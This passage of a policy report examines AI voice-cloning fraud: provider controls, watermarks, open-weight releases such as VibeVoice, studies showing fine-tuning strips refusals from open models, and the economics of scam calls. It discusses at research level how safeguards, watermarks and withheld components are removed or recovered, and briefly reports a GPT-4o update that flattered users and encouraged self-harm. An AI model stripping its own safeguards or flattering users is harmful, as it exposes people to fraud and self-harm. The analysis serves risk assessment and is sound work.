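After a fraud, a provider may be able to identify the account that produced the voice. ElevenLabs says it can trace generated audio to the account that made it, and it refers illegal activity to law enforcement. Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* says the company keeps the recording of the speaker's agreement as evidence. If the fraudster used a false name and a stolen card, though, the account may not reveal who they are.

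Investigators first have to know which company to ask. ElevenLabs offers a public tool that estimates whether its software made a clip. Speechify puts a watermark, a signal that software can recognise, into the audio it generates. It also offers a public check, as a California law requires, which gives only a yes-or-no result. These tools need a recording, and a victim is more likely to have one of a voicemail than of a live call.

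Some labels that identify audio as AI-generated never reach the victim. Alania-2 labels every response in its headers, the technical information sent with the audio over the internet, but a person on the phone receives only the sound. Saygili and colleagues had not yet added a watermark to the sound itself. European law is pushing companies toward this kind of marking. According to Fora Soft, systems already on the market in August 2026 had until 2 December to mark their output in a machine-readable form.

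### What the controls cost honest users

Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* proposes that software should clone a voice only after the speaker has agreed aloud. It also describes cloning as a way for people who have lost their speech to sound like themselves again. These aims can conflict. Someone who expects to lose their voice can record their consent beforehand, but someone who has already lost it may have only old family videos, so a strict live check would block them as well as fraudsters. Brookman suggests that companies consider supervising cloning instead of leaving customers to do it themselves. A supervisor could make exceptions, but that would be slower and more expensive.

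Fraud trainers and researchers, such as the ViKing team, can prove who they are but make requests that look suspicious. A provider could verify their organisation once and then relax the filters for its account. This would help universities and banks more than independent researchers, and it would make a stolen account at one of those organisations more valuable to a fraudster.

Monitoring also reduces privacy. The Consumer Federation of America criticises Speechify for a policy stating that employees do not monitor what users create. Someone who uses the service to read medical letters aloud might choose it for that same policy. On a phone call, a filter that scans the whole conversation also scans the words of the person who answered, who never agreed to the provider's terms. A legitimate call from a clinic or a bank may contain a diagnosis or an account number.

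Companies also have to decide how long to keep what they collect. PatientDesk deletes uploaded recordings seven days after training a professional clone. This limits the damage if someone steals its data, but victims may take longer than a week to discover and report a fraud. Speechify keeps its consent recordings, which makes them more useful to the police but also increases the harm a leak could do.

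### What competitors allow

In March 2025, a fraudster whom Descript turned away could have gone to any of the four companies that accepted a ticked box as proof of consent, so Descript would have kept the fraud off its own service without necessarily preventing it. Weak checks at other companies can also make a strong check less secure. NBC Miami noted that Descript's spoken consent statement was difficult to fake except with a voice clone from another service.

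Strict controls still prevent some fraud if the alternatives are worse, more expensive or harder to find. They matter most when several leading companies adopt them at about the same time, but each company has a reason to wait because it would lose blocked customers to its competitors. Claburn reported in The Register that Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports assessment, accepted that open-source cloning software complicates matters but still thought it worthwhile to push American companies to do better.

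A legal minimum would remove some of the advantage of being lax. According to the complaint against Speechify, existing consumer protection law already forbids such weak checks, and Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* describes a petition for stronger enforcement. The NO FAKES Act, a proposed federal law on digital copies of people's voices, stalled in the Senate on 30 September. According to Fora Soft, the bill relies mainly on removing unauthorised copies after someone complains. That could help an actor whose cloned voice appears in an advertisement, but a scam call is over before anyone can ask for its removal.

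## What control is lost once a model can be downloaded?

A company that hosts a model on its own computers can check its customers, moderate their text and close their accounts. A developer who publishes the weights gives up these controls over anyone who runs a copy on their own computer. The only remaining safeguards are those the developer built into the model or attached to it before publication, and users can try to remove them in private.

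### What changes on the user's own machine

Suppose the fraudster who phoned the retired teacher had run both the language model and the voice model on a home computer. The fraudster might have needed a free account to download the files but not to use them afterwards, so closing an account could not have stopped the next call.

People who download a model can also run it without filters. Developers often publish filters alongside a model, as separate programs that check the user's requests and the model's answers. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider these filters well worth releasing but point out that anyone who has the model can easily disable them.

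The only record of the conversation would have been on the fraudster's disk, so nobody could have compared it with other calls or accounts. For fraud, this is probably the most serious loss of control, because the pattern of use is often a host's best evidence that polite messages come from a criminal.

A downloaded model may still decline an openly criminal request, because its refusals come with the weights. Users can remove these refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further. The first person to do this needs some skill, but others can reuse the result. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

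A developer who discovers a problem after release can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not replace every copy of gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because that model is open-weight and has more than three million downloads a month. Automated systems often download the same files repeatedly, so the model has fewer users than downloads, but OpenAI has no list of who has a copy.

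Some criminals take advantage of this freedom. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Fraudsters may have less need for open-weight models, since a hosted assistant will already translate and polish their messages.

### VibeVoice: a release that Microsoft could not take back

In 2025, Microsoft tried to withdraw a speech model soon after publishing it. The model, part of the VibeVoice family, turns a script into as much as 90 minutes of conversation between up to four speakers. The 2025 dates below come from the project's own page, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), and from a copy that volunteers maintain, vibevoice-community (2025).

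| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 August 2025 | Microsoft publishes the speech-generation model |
| 26 August | The weights of a larger version follow |
| 4 September | With Microsoft's page gone, volunteers post a backup |
| 5 September | Microsoft's page is back, without the speech-generation code and with a statement about responsible use |
| 3 December | Microsoft publishes a smaller, faster speech model with more restrictions |
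| 4 December | The volunteers add support for the new model to their copy |

Microsoft explained that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It did not describe those uses, so the case is evidence about withdrawing a model, not about fraud.

The volunteers were free to keep sharing VibeVoice because Microsoft had published it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and share software as long as they keep the licence notice. When Microsoft took the code down, the volunteers already had a copy. They have since added experimental software for fine-tuning the model to a new language or voice, and each user decides whether to switch voice cloning off.

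Microsoft's own withdrawal was also incomplete. According to vibevoice-community, Microsoft removed both the code and the models, but about a year after the release, Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* still offered the smaller version's weights. Microsoft does seem to have withdrawn the larger version, because Jinstudio's *VibeVoice 1.5B*, a user's copy of Microsoft's documentation, lists it as "Disabled". The volunteers' page still links to the larger version.

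The withdrawal may still have had some effect, though nobody can count the people who gave up looking for the model. Casper and colleagues note that a model can become much less accessible when services stop offering it. Some people would have looked only on the official page, and others might not have trusted a stranger's copy. But VibeVoice was a prominent release, and anyone determined to find a copy could.

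A developer cannot recall the copies of a model that people have downloaded, or the new models they build from its published parts. *TontaubeV1* (Cremer and Cremer, 2026) describes a new speech model that uses components of VibeVoice to produce its final audio. Even if every copy of VibeVoice disappeared, models like this one would still contain pieces of it.

Microsoft took about ten days to discover the unwelcome uses and react. If it had offered VibeVoice only as a hosted service during those days, it might have seen the same behaviour while it could still close accounts or cancel the release. Casper and colleagues recommend research on this kind of staged deployment, in which a developer tries out limited access before publishing the weights. A trial would reveal open misuse, but some people who plan to misuse a model may wait until nobody can watch them.

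### Licence terms

Developers often forbid misuse in the licence. In *AudioCALM*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) present a model that generates speech, sound effects and music and can copy a voice. They plan to release it under a research licence that bans cloning a voice without consent, impersonating identified people and using the model for fraud, but they "do not claim that license clauses alone are sufficient against a determined adversary".

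A licence does influence people with something to lose. A company that wants to build a product on AudioCALM will probably ask a lawyer to read the terms, and a hosting company may remove a copy that breaks them. Microsoft had little of this influence with VibeVoice. Its documentation says the release is not licensed for impersonation without consent or for live "deepfake" phone calls, but the MIT licence contains no such ban. The volunteers who shared the files were not impersonating anyone, however a court might resolve that contradiction.

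Other developers give advice, sometimes in addition to setting conditions. Cremer and Cremer make users responsible for obtaining consent, and say that anyone who deploys TontaubeV1 should authenticate callers, limit and log access, and have a procedure for handling abuse. In *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report*, Arata and Kurihara (2026) warn that their voice-cloning model could make fraud easier, and urge practitioners to consider watermarks, consent checks and limits on deployment.

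Checking consent and keeping a log is good advice for a company that plans to offer the model to the public, because that company would host it. But a fraudster who runs the model on their own computer is both the deployer and the user, so nobody else can check consent or read the log.

### Watermarks and spoken labels

Microsoft says in *VibeVoice Realtime 0.5B*, the documentation for the December model, that every audio file the model generates contains an inaudible watermark and a spoken notice such as "This segment was generated by AI". A spoken notice like that would ruin most scam calls.

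On a hosted service, the provider can add both before the audio leaves its computers. On a private computer, the user controls the software that produces the audio, including any part that adds a label. Microsoft's terms forbid users to disable the watermark or interfere with other safeguards, which suggests it thinks users could do so. Its documentation gives no figures for how often the watermark survives editing, compression or a phone line.

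Even a removable watermark has some value. The December model had about 268,000 downloads in a recent month, and most of those users have no reason to remove the watermark. If one of them made a misleading clip on impulse, an investigator might still find it. But a missing watermark doesn't show where a recording came from, because the recording could be of a real person, from a model that never added a watermark, or from someone who removed it.

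Jinstudio's copy of the original model's documentation lists another measure, logging requests in scrambled form and looking for patterns of abuse. Microsoft could do this wherever it ran the model itself, such as in a public demonstration, but it could not log what people did on their own machines unless the software reported back to the company. The December model's documentation does not list logging as a safeguard.

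### Refusals built to survive fine-tuning

Users can fine-tune a model to stop refusing, so researchers have tried to train refusals that survive this. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works by applying nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight language models, five of which had extra protection. An automated grader then scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers.

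Tampering that removes a model's refusals can also make the model less useful. When Hossain and colleagues tampered with one Qwen model without regard for side effects, its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%. A model that agrees to every request but gets most of them wrong would be of little use to a criminal. For their main results, the researchers therefore counted only tampering that lowered a model's score on that test by no more than a tenth of its original score.

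After the most effective tampering, all 21 models, even the protected ones, scored above 0.74 for harmful answers. The unprotected models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. One Mistral model already had weak safeguards, scoring 0.64 before any tampering.

Most of the models were small by current standards. The researchers also ran a few tests on a model with 32 billion parameters, which reached 0.88, and one with 70 billion, which reached 0.93. Being larger did not protect these two models, although the best open-weight models today are larger than both. The requests covered harmful behaviour in general, so the scores do not measure how well the models would assist with fraud.

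Hossain and colleagues then applied seven published defences to three models, and none withstood the full-strength tampering. Two of the defences reduced the Llama models' scores on the general test to between 7% and 9%, which is no better than guessing, yet the models still gave harmful answers after tampering.

Some defences worked better when the researchers deliberately weakened the tampering. With carefully chosen settings, one defence cut the score for harmful answers from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. Such defences could help against accidents, since Hossain and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless material can erode a model's refusals. A bank that fine-tuned an open-weight model on its own call transcripts could unknowingly weaken its phone agent's refusals. Open-weight agents were already the easiest to manipulate in the simulated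 attacks by Li and colleagues.

Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can only make removing them more burdensome. How much this would deter a fraudster depends on how many calls the added cost is spread over. If a defence added $1,000 to the cost of removing a model's refusals, a fraudster who made 10,000 calls would pay an extra ten cents per call. Anyone who downloaded the modified model from someone else would pay nothing to remove the refusals.

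### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A more durable approach is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. For some, they first removed documents containing at least two terms from a list of warning words, such as "pathogen". The strictest version removed about 8% of the documents. In a gentler version, a second program checked some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones.

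The filtered models performed much worse than the unfiltered model on the targeted biology and equally well on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The models resisted this training, and the researchers report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier safeguards.

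The filtered models still answered well when a question came with a passage that contained the answer. An additional safeguard made this harder, but no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not many, because anyone able to run a hundred could probably run far more. They expect the shortage of good training material to be the bigger obstacle. The relatively harmless biology material in their tests came from a project that cost over $200,000, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

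Fraud lacks almost every feature that made this work. A list of warning words can pick out virology papers, but a scam call consists of greetings, apologies, questions about an account and requests to hurry. A filter that removed every document containing words such as "bank" and "urgent" would remove much ordinary business writing, and the model would still learn to be friendly and persuasive from novels and customer-service chats. Gressel and colleagues found the same difficulty when they ran romance-scam conversations through commercial filters.

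The missing knowledge would also be easy to put back, because a scam's plot fits into a short paragraph that the fraudster can include in the instructions. In Squire's experiment, plain instructions were enough for most models to run an advance-payment scam. The filtered biology models were also vulnerable to users supplying the missing information this way, but a fraudster has far less to supply.

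Removing descriptions of scams from a model's training data would also harm honest users. Police forces and consumer groups publish detailed descriptions so that people can recognise scams. A model trained without these warnings would be less able to help a worried person learn that the sheriff's office does not collect fines in bitcoin.

This comparison is inferred from how the method works, since the *Deep Ignorance* experiments covered only biology, but research on other subjects points in the same direction. In a review of the evidence, Casper and colleagues find that removing data on a whole field of science or engineering can produce a lasting safeguard, while removing data on simpler tendencies, such as toxicity, does not. Even within science, removal has worked poorly for some narrow topics, and one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective. They leave open whether the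 method can separate harmful abilities from closely related useful ones, and give attacking and defending computer systems as an example. Persuading a customer and deceiving one are at least as closely related, so the same question applies to scam calls.

Voice copying does not look any easier to remove by leaving selected recordings out of the training data. Arata and Kurihara trained T5Gemma-TTS on English, Chinese and Japanese speech, but it copied Korean speakers about as closely as the best of the four other systems they compared, according to software that measures how similar two voices sound. The model had learned to copy voices in general. To keep that ability from users, a developer would have to design the system without it or withhold the part that provides it.

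### Publishing only part of a model

In a partial release, a developer publishes the software that generates speech and a few preset voices but withholds the part that copies new voices. Microsoft did this with its December model, saying it had removed a component to prevent users from creating custom voices. The approach looks attractive because most honest users need only a pleasant voice, and it does not depend on users obeying a licence.

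In July 2026, Kim recovered a withheld voice-copying ability from the published parts of one speech model (*Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models*). Few developers publish a model with a part withheld, and one result does not show that every such release would fail. But it does mean that withholding a part does not prove the ability is gone. Developers have to test what the remaining parts can do before release, because they cannot recall published files, even if the model is incomplete.

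Even if a partial release succeeds in withholding voice cloning, scammers can still use the preset voices, which are enough for a call that pretends to be from a bank. How much misuse a partial release prevents also depends on what other developers publish. TontaubeV1 and T5Gemma-TTS, for example, were both released with voice cloning in 2026.

### Why developers publish weights anyway

People who release models usually know about these risks, and several of the warnings above come from them. They argue that the features that prevent control also make open models useful.

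Outsiders can inspect an open-weight model without asking permission. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* credits such models with greater transparency, more widespread testing for weaknesses, and less market concentration. Casper and colleagues cite the release of DeepSeek R1, which enabled independent safety research on a model close to the most advanced of its time. The tampering tests by Hossain and colleagues also required access to the weights.

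A downloaded model stays the same, which also helps researchers because another team can check a result years later. By contrast, Google retrained Gemini after Reuters reported on the scam messages it had written, so nobody outside the company can now repeat those tests on the same model.

The missing log benefits anyone who needs privacy. A clinic that runs a speech model on its own computers can have it read out a diagnosis without sending the text to another company. The clinic must then keep those computers secure for the diagnosis to stay private.

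Liu and colleagues list text-to-speech for assistive devices among the uses of their model. A person who speaks through such a device can keep using a downloaded model even if a company withdraws its hosted voice or raises the price beyond what they can afford. The downloaded model can also recreate their lost voice from old family videos, which a strict live consent check would prevent. This works because nothing checks whose voice the model is copying, which also makes it useful to impostors.

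Running a downloaded voice model can also save money. TontaubeV1 runs on a single consumer graphics card and produces an hour of speech in about five minutes. Cremer and Cremer compared its rhythm and intonation with those of several rivals on 400 passages from English books, and an AI judge rated it level with ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5, a commercial model. The comparison may have favoured TontaubeV1, because it was imitating a recorded reader while ElevenLabs used a stock voice. Reading a book aloud is also easier than holding a phone conversation. Still, a charity that sends thousands of spoken reminders could avoid paying for each one, and a fraudster could make the same saving. The voice was the largest expense in ViKing's calls.

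Open models also help research on detection. A team building software to recognise synthetic speech needs many examples from many generators. If it has the models' weights, it can produce as many examples as it likes, with known settings, and without breaking a provider's rules against imitating people. Liu and colleagues call for more work on detection to accompany their release, as do Arata and Kurihara.

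Not all of these benefits require publishing everything. A developer could contract with selected researchers to inspect the weights and work on detection, though it would then be choosing its own inspectors. Privacy and low cost require a copy on the user's own machine, but the clinic and the charity could manage with preset voices. The people who most need a freely available cloning model are those who want to speak in a voice they have lost, and they are a small group compared with everyone who could download it.

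The Centre for Future Generations proposes a tiered system in which how openly a model is released depends on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. It found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly. Each developer currently sets its own threshold, and one permissive release can make a more cautious developer's restrictions much less effective.

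## How much fraud does withholding a model prevent?

Suppose a developer withholds a voice model that a fraudster had planned to use for scam calls. The fraudster might give up, but might also hire a person to make the calls or switch to another company's voice model. In those last two cases, withholding the model helps only if the substitute is slower, more expensive or less convincing.

The fraud committed with a model can be much larger than the fraud that withholding it would prevent. For example, fraudsters might make 10,000 calls a month with a new model and succeed in 2% of them, leaving 200 victims. Without it, they might make 9,000 calls with the next-best tool and succeed in 1.9%, leaving 171. Withholding the model would then spare 29 people a month. If another developer published an equally good model after six months, the benefit would end, with 174 people spared in total.

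### Marginal risk

Those 29 victims a month are the model's marginal risk, the harm its release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models, based on how security specialists analyse threats. The table applies these steps to a downloadable voice-cloning model.

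| Step | Applied to voice cloning |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | A lone fraudster with modest technical skill phones parents in their child's voice |
| Estimate the risk without the model | Fraudsters already run this scam with human callers and hosted cloning services |
| Describe existing defences | Some hosted services check consent, and some banks question unusual payments |
| Find evidence of what the model adds | The fraudster avoids consent checks, fees and bans, but nobody has measured how many more frauds result |
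| Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition | Phoning the child back works against a good clone as well as a bad one |
| State the uncertainties and assumptions | How many victims never report the scam, how many fraudsters would switch tools, and when an equal model will appear |

Evidence of how much fraud a model adds is the hardest to find. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their steps and found six incomplete. The 2019 study on voice-cloning scams described the threat and its assumptions clearly but did little to compare the risk directly with that of hosted models or other technologies. That comparison is still missing because the FBI and the FTC do not record which model a fraudster used.

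The result also depends on what fraudsters could use instead. A downloadable voice-cloning model helps them a great deal if they have no other way to clone voices, but it saves them only a few dollars and the risk of a ban if they can use a hosted service that just asks customers to tick a box. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that hosted models are safe, because their safeguards fail too.

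"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" found a low marginal risk from open-weight models that search for security flaws in software, partly because a host would struggle to tell attackers from defenders. It found a considerable marginal risk from models that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Users can fine-tune an open-weight image model on a particular person, whereas a host can enforce limits on such images. These two cases suggest that different scam calls need separate assessments. A call from a fake bank resembles the first case, because an honest bank might want the same script. A call in a daughter's cloned voice is more like the second, because a host could require the daughter's consent. Withholding a model should therefore prevent a larger share of cloned-relative scams than of bank scams, although cloned-relative scams account for a very small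 part of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI.

Judging releases by marginal risk can also make each one look harmless. If ten equally good models are available, each developer can truthfully say that removing its model would change almost nothing, even though removing all ten might prevent a lot of fraud. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a 2024 report from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, cautions that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. Kapoor and colleagues do not present their steps as a complete method for deciding on a release. The steps leave out the benefits of openness and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

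### What losing the best tool would cost a fraudster

Heiding and colleagues' study of 4,100 people included an economic analysis that allows rough estimates for the next-best tool. They estimate that building an automated calling system takes 260 hours, or five hours a week for a year. At $62 an hour, roughly the average wage of a machine-learning engineer, that costs $16,120.

Heiding and colleagues tested six voice systems and found that three would earn back the $16,120 outlay. They give the payback time in hours for each of the three, assuming that it makes calls non-stop. Dividing $16,120 by that time gives the implied profit per hour, which can be used to calculate the result after one year.

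| Voice system | Payback time | Implied profit per hour | Result after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 226 days | $2.97 | $9,900 profit |
| Gemini | 282 days | $2.38 | $4,700 profit |
| Sesame | 655 days | $1.03 | $7,100 loss |

If ElevenLabs kept out every fraudster, a fraudster who switched to Gemini would take 56 days longer to break even and earn about half as much in the first year. If Google kept them out as well, a fraudster using Sesame's system would still be losing money after a year, and many people would not bother to start. The other three systems, from Meta, OpenAI and Play.AI, had negative expected profits, so removing them would not reduce this fraudster's earnings.

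ElevenLabs and Google host their systems, so they can keep fraudsters out only by controlling customers' access. Sesame has both a hosted demonstration and a downloadable model, and it is unclear which the estimate describes. If it describes the demonstration, all three profitable systems were hosted, and a ban on publishing weights would not have removed any of them. If it describes the downloadable model, a fraudster could still make about a dollar an hour with it, no matter how strict ElevenLabs and Google became.

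These differences between systems are small compared with the effect of a change in price or success rate. Suppose, for illustration, that running the system costs $10 an hour. A fraudster using ElevenLabs, who takes in $12.97 an hour, would keep $2.97.

| Change | Profit per hour | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| None (ElevenLabs) | $2.97 | 226 days |
| The fraudster has to use Gemini | $2.38 | 282 days |
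| The success rate with ElevenLabs falls by a tenth | $1.67 | 401 days |
| ElevenLabs' running cost falls by a tenth | $3.97 | 169 days |
| The fraudster has to use Gemini, and its running cost falls by a tenth | $3.38 | 199 days |

A 10% drop in the success rate, such as from ten successful calls in a hundred to nine, would reduce this fraudster's profit about twice as much as losing ElevenLabs would. A 23% drop would eliminate the profit. If Gemini's running cost fell by only 6%, losing ElevenLabs would no longer matter.

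A free downloadable voice could therefore increase fraud by making scam calls cheaper, even if it sounded no better than existing voices. In the ViKing study by Figueiredo and colleagues, the ElevenLabs voice made up 72% of the cost of an attack call. If the voice made up the same share of the $10, a fraudster who switched to an equally convincing free one would earn about $10 an hour before paying for the computer, and would break even in 66 days. A developer who checks only whether a new model is more realistic than its rivals could miss this risk.

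The payback times depend heavily on how many hours a day the system calls and how many copies run at once. Few people would believe that their bank was phoning at 3 a.m., and a system that called for only 12 hours a day would take twice as long to pay for itself. But software can make many calls at once, and twenty copies would cover the cost of development in about 11 days with ElevenLabs or 14 with Gemini, if each copy were as profitable as the first. At that scale, losing ElevenLabs would delay the break-even point by only about three days but would still reduce the profit by a fifth.

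The 260-hour figure may also be too high. The *Financial Times* opinion piece *Voice phishing is AI fraud in real time*, by an AI researcher, argues that building a system that can hold a convincing phone conversation no longer takes much work. A fraudster who needed only 26 hours would spend $1,612 and recover it in 23 days with ElevenLabs.

An earlier study of email phishing shows how much such estimates depend on the assumed success rate. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) estimates that an attacker using AI at US wages would lose $11.20 an hour under the lowest assumption and make $309.60 under the highest. In the version published later, Heiding and co-authors (2026) estimate that automation increases profitability by up to 50 times. That ratio is large partly because a human expert working at foreign wages would make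 only about $6 an hour in the 2024 version's best case.

### When the alternative is a person

According to Heiding and colleagues, a human caller paid US wages would lose $27 an hour. Automation may have less of an advantage than this figure suggests, because a large fraud operation can hire callers outside the US.

In the email study, moving the human work to a low-wage country raised profit by about $29 an hour. If the same wage gap applied to phone calls, the $27 loss would become a profit of about $2 an hour, between the estimates for Sesame and Gemini. However, Heiding commented online that a worker in the Philippines paid about $2 an hour would still be more profitable than the AI voice models, but expects that to change in the coming years.

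Scam compounds can pay their trafficked workers even less, although they also have to house and guard them. Insiders gave this cheap labour as the main reason for not automating fully. A syndicate that already controls hundreds of workers can use them instead of a voice model, so withholding the model would prevent little of its fraud at current prices.

Withholding a model might prevent more fraud by people who work alone. Without software, they would have to make the calls themselves, one at a time. Given the $27 loss, this may not seem worth doing, but that figure includes the caller's time at a normal wage, and someone with no other work may value that time much less. A lone fraudster also risks being recognised by voice and may not speak the victim's language well, and software removes both obstacles.

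### OpenAI's Voice Engine

OpenAI has held back voice cloning for longer than most companies. In March 2024 it previewed Voice Engine, a model that can copy a voice from a 15-second sample, but did not release it widely. According to PulseAugur's *OpenAI previews Voice Engine for custom synthetic voices, citing broad applications*, the company was testing the model with partners in education, translation and assistive communication, and was cautious about a wider release because of possible misuse.

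The public could already hear Voice Engine. PulseAugur's *OpenAI details Voice Engine text-to-speech model and safety research* says it powered ChatGPT's Voice Mode and a limited speech service for developers. OpenAI mainly restricted the ability to copy a new person's voice, and a fraudster posing as a bank does not need that ability.

Access to cloning has since widened but remains restricted. In *Updates for developers building with voice*, Salama (2025) announced broader access to OpenAI's Custom Voices, which can reproduce the sound of an original sample. OpenAI limited it to "eligible customers" for safety. Salama does not say whether Custom Voices uses Voice Engine. OpenAI applied a similar restriction to GPT-Live-1 in September 2026.

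Fraudsters had plenty of other ways to clone a voice throughout this period. They could use ElevenLabs' software, which had produced the fake Biden calls two months before the preview, or a rival product with equally weak consent checks. From August 2025 they could also download VibeVoice. OpenAI therefore probably stopped very few of them by withholding its model.

Withholding the model may have done more to keep voice cloning away from people who were not looking for it. If ChatGPT, which workers in the scam compounds already used every day, had offered to copy any voice, they could have tried it without opening another account, finding another supplier or learning another program. A popular product can increase misuse by making an existing ability more convenient. Nobody has measured this effect, but it justifies OpenAI's caution better than the model's quality does.

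### Block's Dessa

Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, announced a voice model called Dessa on 23 October 2026. Its developers trained it on recordings of human conversation and no text. It can listen while it speaks, laugh mid-sentence and murmur agreement while the other person talks. Block's *Dessa* describes it as a research preview, and the company is offering early access to a small group of AI safety researchers. EconoTimes' *Block Limits Dessa Early Access to AI Safety Researchers* (2026) noted that the project page gives no date for a public release.

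In *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*, Croucher (2026) calls convincing voice models "an incredible gift to scammers". The detection experiments weaken this argument, because listeners already could not reliably tell AI voices from human ones before Dessa appeared. Fraudsters could also use other natural-sounding models. OpenAI opened a new generation of live voice models to developers in May (*Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API*, 2026), and GPT-Live-1 followed in September.

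Two features could still make Dessa useful to a fraudster. It runs on a high-end MacBook, so if Block published the weights, people could use its very natural voice in live conversations without going through a provider. Block also says that Dessa detects emotion, including sarcasm and a voice cracking with sadness, which earlier systems often missed or did not respond to.

However, the demonstrations do not show that Dessa could follow a scam script. Block says nobody steers Dessa and it chooses its own words, voice and personality. A bank scam needs a caller that keeps to a role, asks for the right code and repeats it accurately. To do that, Dessa would need further training or a connection to another model. The published recordings are also hand-picked, as Croucher points out, so they are weak evidence of how an average call would go.

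Early access for safety researchers lets Block test these points before deciding whether to release the model more widely. Asking volunteers to play scam victims would be more informative than asking listeners how human Dessa sounds. The researchers could use the same script with Dessa, GPT-Live-1 and a downloadable voice system to measure how much Dessa adds to what scammers can already do.

Block's lead over other developers may be short. It trained Dessa on a single Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized computer that many companies can afford to rent. Others would still need the recordings and the expertise, but they now know that the method works.

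Withholding Dessa also limits its beneficial uses. Block wants voice systems to notice when a person is in pain or distress, and Croucher suggests that older people might find it easier to use a health hotline that converses naturally. A company could offer much of this through a hosted service, but callers would then have to trust the company with recordings of their voices.

### The case for restricting release

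The best argument for restriction is that publication is irreversible. When nobody knows how much fraud a model will cause, a developer who waits can still either release it or withhold it. Waiting can be reasonable even if the expected harm is fairly small, provided that the delay does not harm honest users too much.

Even a temporary delay has value. In the example at the start, a six-month delay spared 174 people, and the later release of an equally capable model would not undo that. Banks and phone companies can also use the time to prepare, especially if the developer shows them what to expect.

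OpenAI temporarily withheld the larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, releasing four versions of increasing size between February and November 2019. Kapoor and colleagues report that OpenAI found no evidence of misuse during that time. This result is hard to interpret because the delay may have prevented misuse, few people may have wanted to misuse the model, or OpenAI may have been unable to see how people used the released versions.

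Restriction also makes fraud harder to set up. Running a chain of downloaded models during a live call takes more skill than opening an app, and many fraudsters lack that skill. Some will buy a finished kit instead, but then they have to pay and trust a criminal. Each obstacle deters some people, usually the less committed ones.

If the best models are available only through hosted services, fraudsters who want them have to open accounts. Opponents of restriction often point out that fraudsters already use hosted models. A supporter can reply that OpenAI discovered the Cambodian operations because the groups used its hosted models, and that it could not have done so if they had used downloaded ones.

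This argument holds only if hosting companies are reasonably strict. Restricting open-weight models would achieve little if fraudsters could switch to a hosted service that accepted any name, read out any script and never checked its alarms. Better controls on hosted services therefore make withholding weights more effective.

### The case against restricting release

Opponents of withholding models can reply that phone fraud does not require an advanced model. A scam caller has to sound plausible, remember a short story and answer predictable questions. Models that people have already downloaded can do much of this, and new restrictions will not remove those copies. A better model helps a great deal with finding an unknown flaw in a bank's software, but much less with telling someone that there is a problem with their bank card.

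On this view, each new release adds less to fraud than the one before it. A language model that writes slightly better English may add almost nothing. A model that makes live voice cloning easy on an ordinary laptop could add more, because it would remove costs and technical obstacles that still stop some people.

Restricting release in one country may also fail because developers elsewhere publish their own models. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees warned that anyone with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power can strip the safeguards from the Chinese company Zhipu's newest model. An American developer had reported that this model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic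 had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

Five months is a useful guide to how long a withheld ability can stay out of open-weight models, but it concerns one of the hardest tasks in computing. The delay for scam conversations is probably shorter, since much weaker models can already hold them. Foreign releases may not continue, however. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

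Restriction mostly harms honest people, who would lose the privacy, savings and open inspection that downloadable models allow. Kapoor and colleagues add that relying on a few models can spread the same weakness across many organisations. If most banks rented their phone agents from one company, a trick that fooled one bank's agent might fool the others. The researchers also object to a handful of developers deciding what everyone's AI may say.

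These drawbacks are more certain than the reduction in fraud, which supporters of restriction have not measured. Restriction may still prevent some fraud, especially fraud that uses voice cloning. The disagreement depends largely on how many fraudsters would stop if they lost a particular model and how long they would take to get an equal one, neither of which is known.

### What governments and developers have examined

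NTIA's 2024 report was the US government's main attempt to answer this question in general terms. NTIA counted a risk from open-weight models as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from similar models with private weights, greater than the risk from other technologies such as search engines and smaller AI models, and if future releases would add to the risk from open-weight models already in circulation.

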